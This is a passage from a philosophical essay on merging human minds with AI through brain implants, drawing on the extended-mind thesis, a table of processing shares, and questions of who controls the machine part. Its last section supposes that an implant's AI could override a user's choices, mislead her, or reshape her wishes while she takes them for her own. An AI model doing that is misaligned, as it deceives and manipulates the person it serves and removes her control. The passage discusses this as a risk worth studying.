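Bostrom's objection is very strong if a merger only means a faster connection, but people use "merger" for three arrangements. The machine may be a servant that a person commands by thought, an outside system that counts as part of her mind, or new machinery that does some of her thinking.

Present implants are at most the first of these. The man with ALS gives an order and Grok carries it out, which is a great benefit to someone who can't type. OpenAI describes brain interfaces as a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI", which implies that the person and the AI remain separate. A healthy woman who thinks her orders instead of saying them gains a little time and perhaps some privacy. She doesn't become more intelligent, and all the arguments about whether a life of being served is good enough still apply to her.

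Blania hopes for more. He told Core Memory that a device of this kind matters as much as human-level AI because it would help people understand and imagine more, which would make the AI "meaningful to us". He seems right about what people would want from a merger, but a fast link might not provide it. Merge Labs told Swetlitz that it was too early to say what its users would be able to do.

### Otto's notebook

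In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook, and Inga, who relies on her memory. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Otto looks up the address in his notebook, Inga remembers it, and they each set off. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

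They gave four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- He always has it, and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts what he reads in it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Suppose the teacher keeps her human brain and has an implant that gives her instant access to a superintelligence. It is always there and easy to use, and after a few years she may accept its answers as readily as her own memories. But it lacks the fourth feature, because most of what the superintelligence tells her will be new to her, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he has put in it. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the fourth feature was necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. But if it isn't necessary, she would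 believe millions of things that had never crossed her mind, simply because she could have asked about them.

The third feature raises a different problem, because the less she checks the machine's answers, the better it qualifies as part of her mind. If someone rewrote Otto's notebook while he slept, he would wake up with false beliefs and not suspect that anything was wrong. A superintelligence could mislead the teacher in the same way.

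Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject this idea, arguing that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook extends his memory but not his understanding. The woman who spent twenty years trying to understand quantum gravity wouldn't be satisfied with an implant that gave her the correct equations, because she could already have looked those up.

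### Less than a thousandth of the mind

If new machinery did the thinking itself, the merged mind might really understand quantum gravity. Suppose engineers connect the teacher's brain to a machine with equal processing power, then keep doubling the machine's power.

| Doublings | Machine part compared with the brain | Brain's share of all processing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 50% |
| 1 | 2 times | 33% |
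| 3 | 8 times | 11% |
| 5 | 32 times | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.098% |

If the nonbiological part of a mind starts out equal to the brain and its capacity doubles ten times, the brain would then do 1/1,025 of the work. At one doubling every two years, this would take 20 years. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of people's minds to become thousands of times as capable as the biological part, and he presents this as good news.

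What the brain contributes to a merged system matters more than how much of the processing it does, so a small share need not mean a small role. About 80% of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, yet few people would say that 80% of a person is in her cerebellum. A rider has much less muscle than her horse and still decides where they go.

Suppose engineers connect a teacher's brain to an AI, and the merged mind designs a bridge. If the design would have been exactly the same with her brother's brain connected instead, she made no difference to it. A bench in the middle, added because she likes to stop and look at rivers, would show that she did. But a client can influence an architect's plans that much without knowing any engineering. To have grown, she must also be able to understand why the bridge stands up.

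It may be too strict to require her to see how the machine part reached its answer. When people search for a word and it comes to them, they don't know how their brain found it, but the thought is still theirs. The teacher might likewise experience the design of the bridge as her own thought.

Another test is to cut the link between the teacher and the machine part. If the machine finishes the bridge while she can no longer understand the drawings, it was probably doing the designing and she was contributing little. If neither can continue without the other, there is a better case for calling them one mind. The test is not conclusive, because a person who lost most of her own brain might not understand her old drawings either.

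The best model for a real merger may be the brain itself. Its two halves communicate through a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, and people don't normally think of either half as the other's servant. Zheng and Meister's limit of 10 bits a second applies to what people do, and much more may pass between parts of the brain. A link as wide as that bundle might let a brain and a machine share half-formed thoughts instead of messages. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, so matching the bundle would take nearly 200,000 times as many connections. Merge Labs also thinks bandwidth has to rise by "several orders of magnitude", according to a description reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*. Even with such a link, the teacher would be joining a machine that might soon be a thousand times her size, whereas the halves of a brain are about the same size and have grown up together.

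A further difficulty is that merger seems safest on the theories of identity that give the teacher the least reason to want it. If she is her brain, she survives the merger because her brain is still there, but the machine part is not her and she hasn't grown. If the machine part becomes part of her, she has grown, but she faces Schneider's objection that changing the pattern of a mind may end the person.

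Merging with AI may also fail to let people keep up with the machines, as Musk wants, because a rival can leave out the slow human brain. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong chess player using a computer could often beat a computer alone. As the programs improved, the human had less to add, and now a player who overrules a top program usually makes the move worse. The human part of a merged mind could likewise hold it back if the rest had to wait for it. If the rest didn't wait, the human part would be going along for the ride, as Musk said, with little influence over what the merged mind did.

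### Who controls the machine part?

A machine part that has to read faint signals will sometimes have to guess what its user means. OpenAI expects AI systems for brain interfaces to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", and Neuralink has already shown a cursor that jumps straight to the user's predicted target. Suppose a man wants to turn down an invitation. The signal from his brain favours "no" by two to one, but the software also takes into account that he accepts nine invitations out of ten. Together these give odds of 9 to 2 in favour of "yes", or about 82%, so the software accepts for him. He would notice that mistake, but he might miss a long series of smaller ones, such as letters slightly friendlier than he felt.

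The teacher would find it harder to direct a much more capable machine part. If she could steer it only by making choices at 10 bits a second, she could answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second. If it made a billion such choices a second, she would decide at most one in 100 million of them. She could still set its general aims, as the owner of a large company does without reading every invoice, but she would have to trust it with the rest. She would be in the same position as someone with a superintelligent servant, except that the machine part would be harder to remove than a servant would be to dismiss.

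Altman's team would also need both members to have compatible aims. If the machine part has no aims of its own and only adds to what the human can do, there is one agent, and the problem is to keep her in charge. If it does have aims, there are two agents, and the machine is a thousand times as capable as she is. It might change her wishes to suit its own, and since it would be supplying most of her thoughts, she might mistake the new wishes for her own.

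Other people may have power over the machine part too. A company that can update it, slow it down or switch it off dominates her in Pettit's sense, even if it never does so. Owning the hardware and keeping it at home would help, but she would probably still need someone to repair it. She also could not always refuse an implant. Swetlitz reports that investors imagine a future in which people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Some, like the gardener, would do it only to keep up with their neighbours.

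People with much simpler implants have already faced part of this problem. In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that the device had become part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, although she and her husband had tried to keep it. She lost a warning system and was left with the brain she had before. If the teacher's supplier failed after ten doublings, she would lose 99.9% of the processing in her mind, and what was left might not understand what the rest had been doing.
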